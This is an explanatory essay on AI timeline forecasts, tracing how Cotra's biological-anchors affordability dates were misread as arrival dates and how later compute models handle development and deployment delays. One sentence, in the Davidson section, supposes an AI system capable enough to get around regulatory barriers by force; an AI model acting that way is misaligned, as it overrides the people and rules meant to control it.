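Many people know the model through summaries, several of which describe its output as the date when AI arrives. *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* is a 2021 summary for general readers by Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders. Karnofsky correctly described the question as when training would be "cheap enough that we can expect someone to do it". But he then said readers could roughly treat the model's chart as the probability that transformative AI "is developed by the year in question", while noting that the report had more nuance. The phrase "expect someone to do it" links the two descriptions, because the dates for affordability and development are almost the same if a developer will train the system as soon as it is cheap enough.

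Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, summarized the results as even odds of transformative AI by 2052, without mentioning affordability. Epoch AI's guide stated the report's question correctly but headed the table of results "P(TAI before…)". A reader who copied the numbers from that summary or this table would not have seen that they referred to the cost of a training run.

Later writers also changed the required ability. Cotra forecast when one developer could afford to train a model that might transform the economy, but they presented her result as a forecast of AGI, or AI that matches people at nearly every cognitive task. Davidson noted in 2023 that Cotra's explicit target was transformative AI, but said that her framework could also forecast AGI. His report then compared a "median predicted AGI year" of 2043 from his own model with 2053 from Cotra's. By 2026, Astral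 Codex Ten was describing the 2020 result as "an AGI timeline centered around the 2050s".

None of these writers was obviously careless. Cotra herself had used nearly the same number as a forecast of arrival, and a short label does little harm in a debate about whether AI will come in this century or the next. It does more harm when someone compares the model's median with the median of a crowd that was forecasting a public announcement. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* later argued that the model was better suited to setting bounds than to picking a year.

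### Cotra's 2022 update

In August 2022, Cotra published a new forecast in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, with a median of about 2040 and a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. These are arrival dates, since she described them as her own expectations and discussed the chance of transformative AI "occurring" in a particular year. She also wrote that the 2020 figures, including the median of 2050, had been close to her "all-things-considered probabilities" at the time.

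The right comparison is therefore between 2050 and 2040, since both are forecasts of transformative AI itself. Measuring from 2052 would compare an affordability date with an arrival date, though this would overstate the change by only two years. The update is less clear about what has to happen for transformative AI to "occur". A developer would only need to have trained a transformative model to meet Cotra's definition of one, but her broader definition of transformative AI requires economic growth to speed up tenfold, which could happen years later.

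In October 2022, two months after the update, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2039, thirteen years earlier than the model's 2052 but only one year earlier than Cotra's own forecast of 2040. Of the twelve years between the model's date and Cotra's forecast, two came from switching from an affordability date to an arrival date in 2020, and the other ten came from Cotra changing her mind about how soon transformative AI would arrive.

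## Could transformative AI arrive before the affordability date, or long after it?

Cotra went from a median affordability date of 2052 to a median arrival date of 2050 by assuming that the reasons for transformative AI to arrive later or earlier than the affordability date roughly cancel. It would arrive later if another ingredient, such as training data, were missing, and earlier if there were a cheaper way to build it.

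### Why it could arrive later

In her 2020 report, Cotra wrote that "datasets or robustness testing or regulatory compliance" might hold up a project that could already afford the compute. Karnofsky quoted the passage in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). Without the right data, a developer can't train the system. Robustness testing, which checks that a system still behaves properly in unfamiliar conditions, comes after training and delays the announcement or release. A regulator could delay either training or release, depending on which needs permission.

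Readers of Karnofsky's reply argued about training data. One called it luck that language models learn by predicting the next word and that there was plenty of text to predict, and doubted that equally good material existed for harder tasks. To learn to run a research project, for instance, a model might need a training environment, a setting where it can attempt the work many times and get a score. Another reader answered that money can buy most kinds of data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for a training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build environments and collect data. The first reader replied that this works for things like translated sentences, where people know what to collect, but that nobody knew what data a general system would need.

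Even the optimistic version takes five years, so the lag is five years if the company hires those people when the compute becomes affordable. If it hires them five years earlier, there may be no lag.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky added that a developer must also hire researchers and run experiments. Doubling the budget doesn't halve the time this takes, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Cotra's compute requirement already allows two to five years for such work, so only the time beyond that counts as extra delay. Karnofsky also accepted that some tasks may be impossible to learn by trial and error, however much a developer spends on it, in which case the wait could last indefinitely.

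Even after a company has the money for more compute, new capacity takes time to arrive. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to that lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute, probably worth more than $15 billion, had been growing 2.2-fold a year. That rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The estimate applies mainly to a company's whole stock, though, and the largest training runs could grow faster if companies gave them a bigger share.

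A developer might also be reluctant to spend the full affordable sum. In the previous section's example, the training run costs about $460 billion when it becomes affordable in mid-2046. Cheaper computing and better algorithms reduce that cost by about 40% a year, so a developer would save about $180 billion by waiting one year. Fear of a rival would be a reason not to wait. If no developer would spend more than 0.1% of GDP on a run, instead of 1%, the run would be delayed until late 2050. Cotra's model already forecasts willingness to pay, so this delay would mean that its affordability date was wrong. If a forecast considers only what a developer *could* pay, the delay would instead be a lag between the affordability date and the training run.

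### Why it could arrive earlier

The model estimates the cost of only one route to transformative AI, training a single large model. Karnofsky thought a combination of specialised systems, the alternative Cotra had described to Filan, was more likely. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first, which would attract funding and let companies collect data on how people use them. The systems would gradually take on broader work until some combination of them could automate enough of science and technology to be transformative, without anyone having carried out the training run whose cost Cotra estimated.

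Researchers might also find a much cheaper method, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, that needs far less trial and error. Such a method would be separate from the steady algorithmic progress already in the model. If that progress sped up, the affordability date itself would move earlier, so transformative AI would arrive before the affordability date only if a method outside the trend produced it first.

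Early AI could speed up AI development too. Karnofsky described a feedback loop in which profitable applications attract investment, the investment improves algorithms and chips, and the improvements make more applications profitable. AI systems may also do some of the research, which Davidson's later model includes. The loop would bring forward the arrival of transformative AI and also make the affordability date earlier than the trends of 2020 implied.

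### The soft upper bound

Cotra reasoned that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well develop it "through that route or any cheaper route". If a taxi to the airport costs $50, a traveller need not pay more than $50, and may pay less by finding a bus. In the same way, if the large-model route works, its date limits how late transformative AI should arrive:

arrival date ≤ affordability date of the large model + time needed to build it

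This is why Karnofsky called Cotra's median a "soft upper bound". The bound is soft because a large model might not work, might need more compute than Cotra estimated, or might take years to build.

Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought Cotra's probabilities were too low, partly because of this argument and partly because they gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute. Cotra agreed that her probabilities looked too low because of this argument, but thought other distortions biased them upward. She decided to treat the output as a "rough central estimate" of when someone would develop transformative AI.

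### Why the lag is not a fixed number of years

Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI arriving by a date only a few years away, such as 2025, because developers would have had little time to build everything they needed besides compute. She expected it to understate the chance for a date like 2075, since researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

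This makes the probability curve steeper than the model's. It starts lower, crosses the model's curve near the middle and ends higher. In the table below, the model's dates and Cotra's 2050 are real, while 2035 and 2080 are invented to show the shape.

| Chance of transformative AI | Model's date | With a fixed four-year delay | With a correction like Cotra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2031 | 2035 | 2035 |
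| 50% | 2052 | 2056 | 2050 |
| 78% | 2100 | 2104 | 2080 |

Cotra's correction moves the early dates later and the late dates earlier, because the lag between affordability and arrival depends on how much compute turns out to be necessary. In the worked example, a requirement of 10^29 FLOP becomes affordable in 2031, when developers may still lack the data. A requirement of 10^37 FLOP becomes affordable in 2059, which gives researchers 28 more years to find another way to build transformative AI. Adding the same number of years to every date would therefore make at least one end of the curve wrong.

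Cotra thought these outside considerations mattered less than the uncertainty within the model, but they could still move a median a long way. Karnofsky relied heavily on the same report, yet his median was about 2060, ten years later than Cotra's. He also knew several people who had drawn on the report and expected transformative AI within 15 years. Some of them may have changed the weights on the anchors, which would count as disagreement within the model.

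Some of the gap between 2052 and Karnofsky's later date of 2060 reflects his caution rather than expected development time. He said he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics would mean a probability of 60–65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the starting date

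Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the calculation itself. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue with forecasters, including Moravec and a representative of Open Philanthropy. In it he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The computing power available is rising and the amount required is falling, so the two must meet at some point, but forecasters can't work out when from the available computing power alone.

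Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation doesn't show when AGI will arrive. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thought they used computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only looks more sensible because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

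Cotra's model accounts for growing knowledge by estimating algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky tested that estimate against the past. If the compute required for a given result halves every two to three years, algorithms became roughly 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. A researcher with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times as much compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. But in 2006 researchers could not properly train networks more than a few layers deep, so extra compute would have helped them little. In 2007, a winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models because there was no standard way to get better results by training one much larger model. New methods later made it possible to use compute that had been almost useless, and a steady halving rate doesn't describe that kind of change.

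Yudkowsky did think the direction of the error was predictable. Knowledge rarely goes backwards, so the computation needed to build a mind by the most efficient known method keeps falling. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, lowered that by about ten orders of magnitude. Researchers have good reason to look for the next reduction, and if the forecast was centred on 2050, they had three decades to find it.

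He was also suspicious of the date because Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050, which was thirty years away. That fits "Platt's law", a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt, which says that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future.

The imaginary representative then asks whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky replies that the large-model route probably wouldn't work. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. The representative objects that if the route works, Cotra's date is an upper bound, and if it doesn't, there is no obvious reason to call her date too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the point has some force, but maintains that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and that his own, separate view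 of AI makes Cotra's dates look too late.

The first claim is a more serious problem for converting affordability dates into arrival dates. If Yudkowsky is right, adding or subtracting a lag can't fix the forecast, because the affordability date is itself nearly meaningless.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism addressed a prediction the report didn't make. Cotra had explicitly considered other routes and other kinds of AI. Her large-model route was useful for setting a limit, which requires weaker assumptions than a prediction. The computation needed to rerun evolution might be a poor median estimate, but Karnofsky still thought it relevant, because people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, even if they work differently.

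He answered the comparison with 20 watts similarly. He would take a power-based forecast seriously if AI performance rose steadily with the power used for computing, and if AI had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought computation did have properties like these.

The two men disagreed about whether the large-model route would work. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT could probably produce transformative AI, given enough compute and decades of new ideas and training environments. He also thought it was a mistake to be confident that a new approach would replace deep learning by 2040.

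Karnofsky used the report to judge which probabilities were reasonable:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

He conceded that the report gave people who expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds, since an upper bound of 2052 is compatible with arrival in 2030.

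### How the arguments look in 2026

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded in his 2026 retrospective that Cotra's method had done better than Yudkowsky expected. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and effective compute was still a useful measure of progress. The most notable change since 2020 came around 2024, when developers began to improve results by letting models use more computation while answering, but Alexander thought this was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. AI systems also did not stall near GPT-4's level, and by 2026 they could do tasks that take people hours. However, Yudkowsky's guess was about the exact GPT design and the training methods of 2021, and developers have since added new kinds of training.

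Yudkowsky did better on the date. As Alexander described it, Yudkowsky reasoned that AGI would arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed early or the long wait until the 2050s would give researchers time to invent something better. Alexander judged that deep learning was succeeding early.

If transformative AI arrives around 2030, it will be more than twenty years ahead of Cotra's affordability date of 2052, but it could still come a year or two after someone could first afford to train it. Algorithms improved much faster than the 30% or so a year that Cotra had assumed, which moved the actual affordability date earlier too.

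This also counts against part of Cotra's correction. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near future, but according to the retrospective, the model gave less than a 10% chance to its arriving as early as today's typical median forecast. The error in algorithmic progress was much larger than any plausible allowance for data or testing. In that sense Cotra was right that uncertainty inside the model mattered more than adjustments outside it, but she had in mind uncertainty about the compute requirement, and the error was in the rate of progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for using single values for such rates instead of ranges.

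Nothing so far contradicts Karnofsky's view that transformative AI is likely by 2060. But a Metaculus median of April 2030 implies a chance of more than 50% by 2036, and 50% was the highest figure he found understandable. The comparison is rough because Metaculus asks about general AI, while Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI. His 50% limit also couldn't have come from the upper bound, which doesn't restrict how early AI might arrive. He argued against early dates mostly from the lack of strong arguments for them and from the burden of proof.

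Yudkowsky reopened the dispute in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that Open Philanthropy's position in 2020 had centred on Cotra's thirty-year median, that its leaders, when they disagreed with her, had mostly expected even later dates, and that these mistaken beliefs had controlled funding. Karnofsky's median of 2060 fits that description. But Cotra had told Filan in 2021 that the most important question for funding was whether there was a good case for a chance in the tens of percent of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, and she believed her report had made one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would persuade others to build AI without persuading them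 that it was dangerous.

In the same debate, one forecaster remembered replacing Cotra's inputs with his own soon after the report came out and getting a median of about 2030. A critic objected that if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition was choosing the date. The forecaster replied that working with the model had changed his intuition. The twenty-year difference supports the critic's complaint that the method only loosely constrains the date. The difference also came entirely from the inputs, since the assumed lag between affordable compute and a working system stayed the same.

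## How do later compute models treat delays in development and deployment?

Cotra allowed for the lag between affordable compute and a working system by judgement, outside her model. Later forecasters modelled more of the delay, including the time needed to expand chip production. They still left out most of the time between building a capable system and using it, and some then adjusted their dates by judgement. Four examples are Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) and GATE (2025), and the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model (December 2025).

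### What "readily" means in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson estimated how long AI "takeoff" would last, measured from the year when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the year when it could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain, such as working out why a pipe leaks, but not turning the wrench to fix it. He weighted each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

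The model's median date for the end of takeoff, published in a report for Open Philanthropy, is 2043. The end of takeoff is the first year in which AI could readily automate every cognitive task.

"Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging their work so that AI can take over the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. They don't have to have started. Suppose that in 2043 an insurer could hand its claims to AI after nine months of preparation. The model's date is 2043 whether the insurer starts at once and finishes in 2044, or waits to see how its competitors get on and so could finish in 2050.

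The definition also turns some of the adoption lag into a compute requirement. If insurers would need five years to reorganise their records for the AI of 2040, that AI can't readily handle claims, even if it does well in a demonstration. The forecast date is therefore later, when there is a better system that needs less help, and training that system takes more compute. Cotra's allowance for experiments works similarly. So a forecaster who adds an adoption lag to 2043 should use the lag for a system that is easy to adopt, which may be much shorter than the lag for an early version that is hard to adopt.

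Davidson also distinguished between performing a task and automating it. AI can perform a task if a single copy can do it. AI can automate the task only if there is enough computing power to run it in place of everyone who does the task now. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, if people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email only when the available computers can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day.

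This changes most of his results by less than a year, because training takes so much more compute than running the trained system. His central estimates were 10^36 FLOP to train AGI and 10^16 FLOP per second to run one copy. If the training run lasted 10^7 seconds (about four months), the chips would have to perform 10^29 FLOP per second. Afterwards, the same chips could run 10^13 copies, more than a thousand for every person alive.

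With so much computing power available, full automation could come before anyone trains a model that meets the AGI requirement. A developer could train a smaller model and run it for longer on each problem, or generate many answers and keep the best. Davidson cited an OpenAI result in which choosing the best of 100 solutions to maths problems helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Including this option in his forecasting model moved his best-guess date about five years earlier.

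### Which delays are in Davidson's equations

Most of the delays in the Full Takeoff Model come before the training run. Davidson expected chip supply to limit AI companies more than their willingness to pay would. He pointed out that nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, when Nvidia, which had a large share of the market, earned about $10 billion from data centres. He therefore assumed that world spending on computing would double only about every three years, even after investors wanted much more. He based this partly on how long it takes to build a chip factory.

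The model tracks the world's stock of chips and adds each year's production to it, so a better chip design doesn't immediately improve every computer. Users can also add a lag between designing a chip and starting to manufacture it. Cumulative spending on hardware research also responds slowly. If growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17% a year, growth in cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10%.

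Investors also need time to notice what AI can do. Davidson assumed they would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and that spending on chips and research would then grow faster. The 2043 date already includes all these delays, so adding them again would count them twice.

Davidson's model has almost no delay after the training run. AI takes over a task as soon as the largest run is big enough and there are enough chips to replace the workers. Davidson named regulation, resistance from established firms and the effort of fitting AI into a workflow as possible causes of delay, but the equations include none of them. The model also has no separate delay for gathering data or building training environments, and workers whose tasks are automated move immediately to tasks that AI can't yet do.

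Two years before full automation, world output doubles every 2.4 years in the median results of Davidson's model. One year before, it doubles every 0.7 years. The simulated economy therefore reaches the growth rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI about two years before AI can automate everything. Davidson warned that these growth rates were probably too high because the model left out the time needed to deploy AI.

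### How slow deployment delays AGI itself

Deployment lags usually come after development, but slow deployment of early AI systems can also delay the development of AGI, because these systems can speed up AGI research only once researchers use them.

Suppose researchers have eight years of work left at their current speed, and that halfway through they build an AI that doubles their speed. If they start using it at once, the second half takes two years and AGI arrives in year six. If they need a year to adopt it, they do one more year of work at the old speed and finish the last three years' worth in a year and a half. AGI then arrives after six and a half years. In general, as long as researchers adopt the AI before the work is finished:

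delay to AGI = adoption lag × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

A year's lag costs half a year if the AI doubles the speed of research, and nine months if it quadruples it.

Davidson estimated that the contribution of early AI to research and the economy brought AGI about six years closer than in Cotra's model. Slow deployment of early systems could therefore delay AGI by roughly six years at most, which is the delay if nobody uses them at all. He expected a much smaller delay because AI research and chip production, which don't involve selling to the public, face fewer regulations and fewer distrustful customers.

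### Davidson's adjustment by eye

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, then used his judgment to adjust the results for factors the model left out. He made takeoff about 30% longer to allow for lags in deploying AI in research, for workers changing tasks, and for routine work such as gathering data. He also raised the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year by about ten percentage points, because AI might improve in a sudden jump.

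| Percentile | Length of takeoff in the model (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

Lengthening the 2.9-year median by 30% gives 3.8 years, but the chance of a sudden jump brings it back to about three. The lags mainly affect the slow scenarios, where the 90th percentile rises by seven and a half years. His estimate allows for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusual effort to slow down, such as holding a system back for more than six months because of catastrophic risks.

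Davidson adjusted the length of takeoff this way, but didn't adjust the model's median date of 2043. If takeoff started on the same date and lasted 30% longer, the median would move to about 2044. That change is smaller than the gap between 2043 and the median of 2045 published by Epoch AI, which programmed the model. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives that median with a takeoff of 3.6 years. John Crox's later rerun gave 2030 and didn't add the missing lags.

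None of these dates is for AI's effect on the world. Davidson distinguished the growth of AI's abilities ("capabilities takeoff") from the growth of its effects ("impact takeoff"). He thought AI would probably go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years. If AI did what people wanted, he expected its actual use to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks in about ten years. The difference of about seven years is his judgement, since the model has no equation for it.

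He also described a case with the reverse order, in which regulation might keep AI out of the economy until a system is capable enough to get around the barriers by force. AI would then have little effect for years and then a very large effect all at once. A fixed adoption lag would be wrong in that case, because the lag would depend on how capable the system is.

### The Direct Approach and its upper bound

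Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI based the Direct Approach on scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. Scaling laws describe how a language model's predictions improve as developers train it with more compute and data. Researchers measure the errors in these predictions as a "loss". Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest, called the excess loss, shrinks as training compute grows.

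The excess loss also determines how much text an ideal judge would need to tell the model's writing from a person's. At an excess loss of 0.2, each token (a word or part of a word) gives the judge 0.2 units of evidence. If the judge needs 2.2 units to go from even odds to 90% confidence, that takes about 11 tokens. At an excess loss of 0.002, it takes about 1,100. Real judges are less sensitive, so they need more text, and the forecaster has to estimate how much more.

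The next step is to choose a valuable task that produces a long text, such as writing a scientific paper. If experts can't distinguish a model's papers from those of good scientists, even after reading them in full, the model can presumably do the intellectual work that goes into a paper. The scaling law then gives the amount of compute at which a model should reach this point.

That amount should be enough, but it may be more than necessary. A model could make scientific discoveries and still write in a style an expert would recognise within a page. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute needed, assuming the scaling law continues to hold and imitating the text requires the ability.

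The bound depends heavily on the length of the text. In DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, excess loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A text ten times as long requires a tenth of the excess loss, which takes about three million times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the longer text makes the date about six and a half years later, a difference longer than most plausible delays for training and testing.

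Forecasters turn the bound into a date by projecting spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, much as Cotra did. If those projections are right, the result is the latest year in which enough compute should become affordable. For example, if the bound is 10^34 FLOP but 10^31 would be enough, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then enough compute becomes affordable three years before the calculated date.

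The calculation doesn't include time for preparing the run, testing the system or putting it to use. It also assumes that data keeps up with compute. Under the 2022 scaling law, training with three million times as much compute requires thousands of times as much text, which could take years to collect or generate. Using an upper bound tends to make the date too late, while leaving out these delays tends to make it too early. The date is therefore an upper bound on when the compute becomes affordable, but the system could arrive later.

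### GATE: delay as a rising price

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI and the world economy together. Each year, an imaginary planner decides how much of the economy's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. The planner maximizes the total value of consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. Investment increases effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. The resulting automation raises output, which pays for more investment.

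According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034. As in Davidson's model, this is the date when AI becomes able to do the work.

GATE accounts for the slow growth of chip production through adjustment costs, which make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion. A single Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and can perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A buyer of ten chips pays roughly that price for each, but if the whole world tries to buy far more compute in one year, the extra chips cost more and more because factories and their suppliers can't expand quickly.

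A planner has a reason to delay when the cost per unit of compute rises with the amount bought in a year. As an invented example, suppose buying x units in a year costs x + 0.1x². Ten units bought in one year cost 20, but five units a year for two years cost 7.5 each year, or 15 in total, so waiting saves a quarter of the money. The length of the delay depends on the expected benefit from AI, because a planner who expects a large enough benefit will pay more to get the compute sooner.

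Research also responds to money with diminishing returns. For software, *GATE* uses the equation

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is the current efficiency, I is spending on software research, and θ sets how productive that research is. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as software improves. If λ is 0.5, four times the spending only doubles the rate of progress. Hardware has an equation of the same form, but better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. If software becomes twice as efficient, effective compute doubles at once. If chips become twice as efficient and a quarter of the stock is replaced in a year, effective compute rises by only 25% that year.

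GATE leaves out the wait for a training run to finish. It adds compute continuously to one running total, as though the largest model were always in training and always ready to use. Epoch AI justifies this on the grounds that developers can release intermediate versions of a model and that, when training budgets grow quickly, most of the total is recent compute. If training compute grows tenfold a year, 90% of the total comes from the past twelve months, and counting the older compute makes a date less than three weeks earlier. If it grows threefold a year, the recent share is 67% and the date is more than four months earlier.

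Using more computation when a model answers can replace some of its training. In GATE's example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP can match one trained with 10^31 FLOP by using up to 100 times as much computation per answer. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that level of capability would arrive a year earlier than through training alone.

GATE includes almost no delay between developing capable AI and using it. The model's planner can use AI for a task once the system is good enough, there is enough compute to run it, and the benefit justifies the cost. Adjustment costs apply to buying chips and other capital, but not to reorganising a company around AI. Users choose between two extreme assumptions, that workers who lose a task to AI move smoothly to other tasks or that they leave the workforce permanently. Neither option includes a period of retraining.

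Unlike real investors, the planner in GATE's standard version knows how AI will develop, so it can start building computing capacity before the most valuable systems exist. Davidson's investors increase spending only after they have seen what AI can do. One optional setting in GATE makes the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, which would normally reduce or postpone investment. Another lets the planner undervalue research whose benefits go to other people. Both can delay AI's arrival, but they represent reluctance to invest rather than time spent testing or adopting a finished system.

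The limits on chip production may also be too strict once AI is very capable. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, found it unclear whether AI in the model could greatly speed up chip factory construction. As far as he could tell, the model's assumptions effectively ignored superhuman performance. If he is right, a delay based on how fast people build factories would be too long in the last years before full automation, even if it is realistic today.

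### The AI Futures Model: milestones inside an AI project

The AI Futures Project defined its main milestones by what AI could do inside a company trying to build AGI. An Automated Coder must do the work of the company's programmers using no more than 5% of the company's compute, so the definition accounts for the cost of running the system, as Davidson's definition of "automate" does. A Superhuman AI Researcher could also match the best human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them.

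One of the later milestones, for work in general, is reached when an AI system could automate 95% of today's remote jobs, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. This resembles "readily", which allows a year, and again nobody has to carry out the automation.

The model starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of programming task that each system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The forecasters extend this trend and judge how long the tasks must be for a system to count as an Automated Coder. They then adjust for changes in the growth of compute and staff, and for AI's help with research.

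METR dates the systems on its graph by their public release. If companies usually test a model for a few months before releasing it, simply extending the trend gives a date that already includes those months. A forecaster would need to subtract them to estimate when an ability will be developed inside the company, and shouldn't add them again when estimating a release date.

The model includes some delays that the group's previous model, from April 2025, left out. With median settings, it forecasts a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, about five years later than the previous model did. Two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from updated estimates of other inputs. The remaining year came from counting the compute needed for experiments, which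 delays development because even a company with unlimited AI programmers has to wait for its computers to run them. In January 2026 the group corrected an error in the comparison, which made the new model's forecast slightly later.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then made a further adjustment by judgement, moving the median that the model gave for the Automated Coder with his settings from late 2030 to mid-2032. He gave two main reasons, of which only the first is a lag. The model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland thought that a shortage of good data could slow development "a bit". The second was that the model might contain mistakes or leave out something nobody had thought of. He had moved his forecast later for the same reason with the previous model, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had.

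Only part of the year and a half is therefore an expected delay, and "a bit" suggests that part is small. If data accounted for a third of the eighteen months, the delay would be six months. None of the time is for announcing the system, releasing it or waiting for customers to adopt it, because the Automated Coder milestone doesn't require those steps. The full eighteen months doesn't measure the lag between affordable compute and deployment, since most of it reflects Lifland's doubts about the model.

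His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030. He listed arguments in both directions, including private information that pointed to an earlier date, and chose the later date out of caution. The added year isn't an estimate of any particular delay either.

Lifland instead shortened the expected period after the Automated Coder. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task) within three years of that milestone from 43% to 60%. He did so partly because the model left out AI's help with designing and producing chips and with the rest of the economy.

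### The four treatments compared

| Model | What its date refers to | Delays in the equations | Delays left out | Changes by judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, with up to a year of preparation still to come | Growth of chip production, slow returns to research, investors noticing AI | Gathering data, testing, release, adoption, workers changing tasks | Takeoff about 30% longer, with more chance of a sudden jump; the 2043 date is unadjusted |
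| Direct Approach | Latest year in which enough training compute should be affordable | Only the time for compute and algorithms to reach the bound | Preparing the run, gathering data, testing, release, adoption | Choice of task length and of how sensitive human judges are; neither is a lag |
| GATE | AI can do the tasks and there is enough compute to run it | Rising cost of fast expansion, diminishing returns to research, replacement of old chips | Waiting for a run to finish, reorganising firms, retraining workers | None as a fixed number of years; users can make investors less certain |
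| AI Futures Model | AI reaches an ability inside an AI project | Growth of compute and staff, compute for experiments | Separate data shortages, announcement, adoption | Lifland adds about 1.5 years, only partly for data; Kokotajlo adds one year out of caution |

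## What has to happen before a crowd forecast resolves?

Most compute models produce a date for something nobody has to demonstrate. Forecasting sites and prediction markets need an event that outsiders can see, because someone has to settle the question and score or pay the forecasters. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a trader offered to open a new market on AGI but said it needed something "publicly observable". If a company built AGI and kept it secret, nobody could settle the bet.

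A crowd forecast may resolve on a public description of a system, a company's announcement, a product launch or a growth figure. Surveys can ask directly about what is possible, because nobody has to resolve the answers.

### The date of a public description

The two Metaculus questions on general AI are about when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Both resolve to the first date on which the public can learn what the system does from "a talk, press release, paper, or other report", regardless of when it was devised or tested. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints this rule for the question with the easier test, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies it for the harder one.

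A system can therefore qualify without being released, for example if a company describes it in a paper but never lets customers use it. A secret system doesn't qualify, however capable it is. Both questions are therefore about when a system is announced, which is step 5 in the chain from affordable compute to a changed economy.

The rules require less than the word "tested" suggests. Either question can resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. The harder question can also resolve by a majority vote of its author and two AI experts, while the easier one goes to a similar vote only if people dispute whether a system qualifies.

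Each question has four conditions, and a single system must meet all of them:

| | Easier test ("weakly general") | Harder test ("general") |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Questions | 90% on puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to | 90% on average on exam questions from many fields |
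| Technical skill | Beat 75% of students in the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with the first answer |
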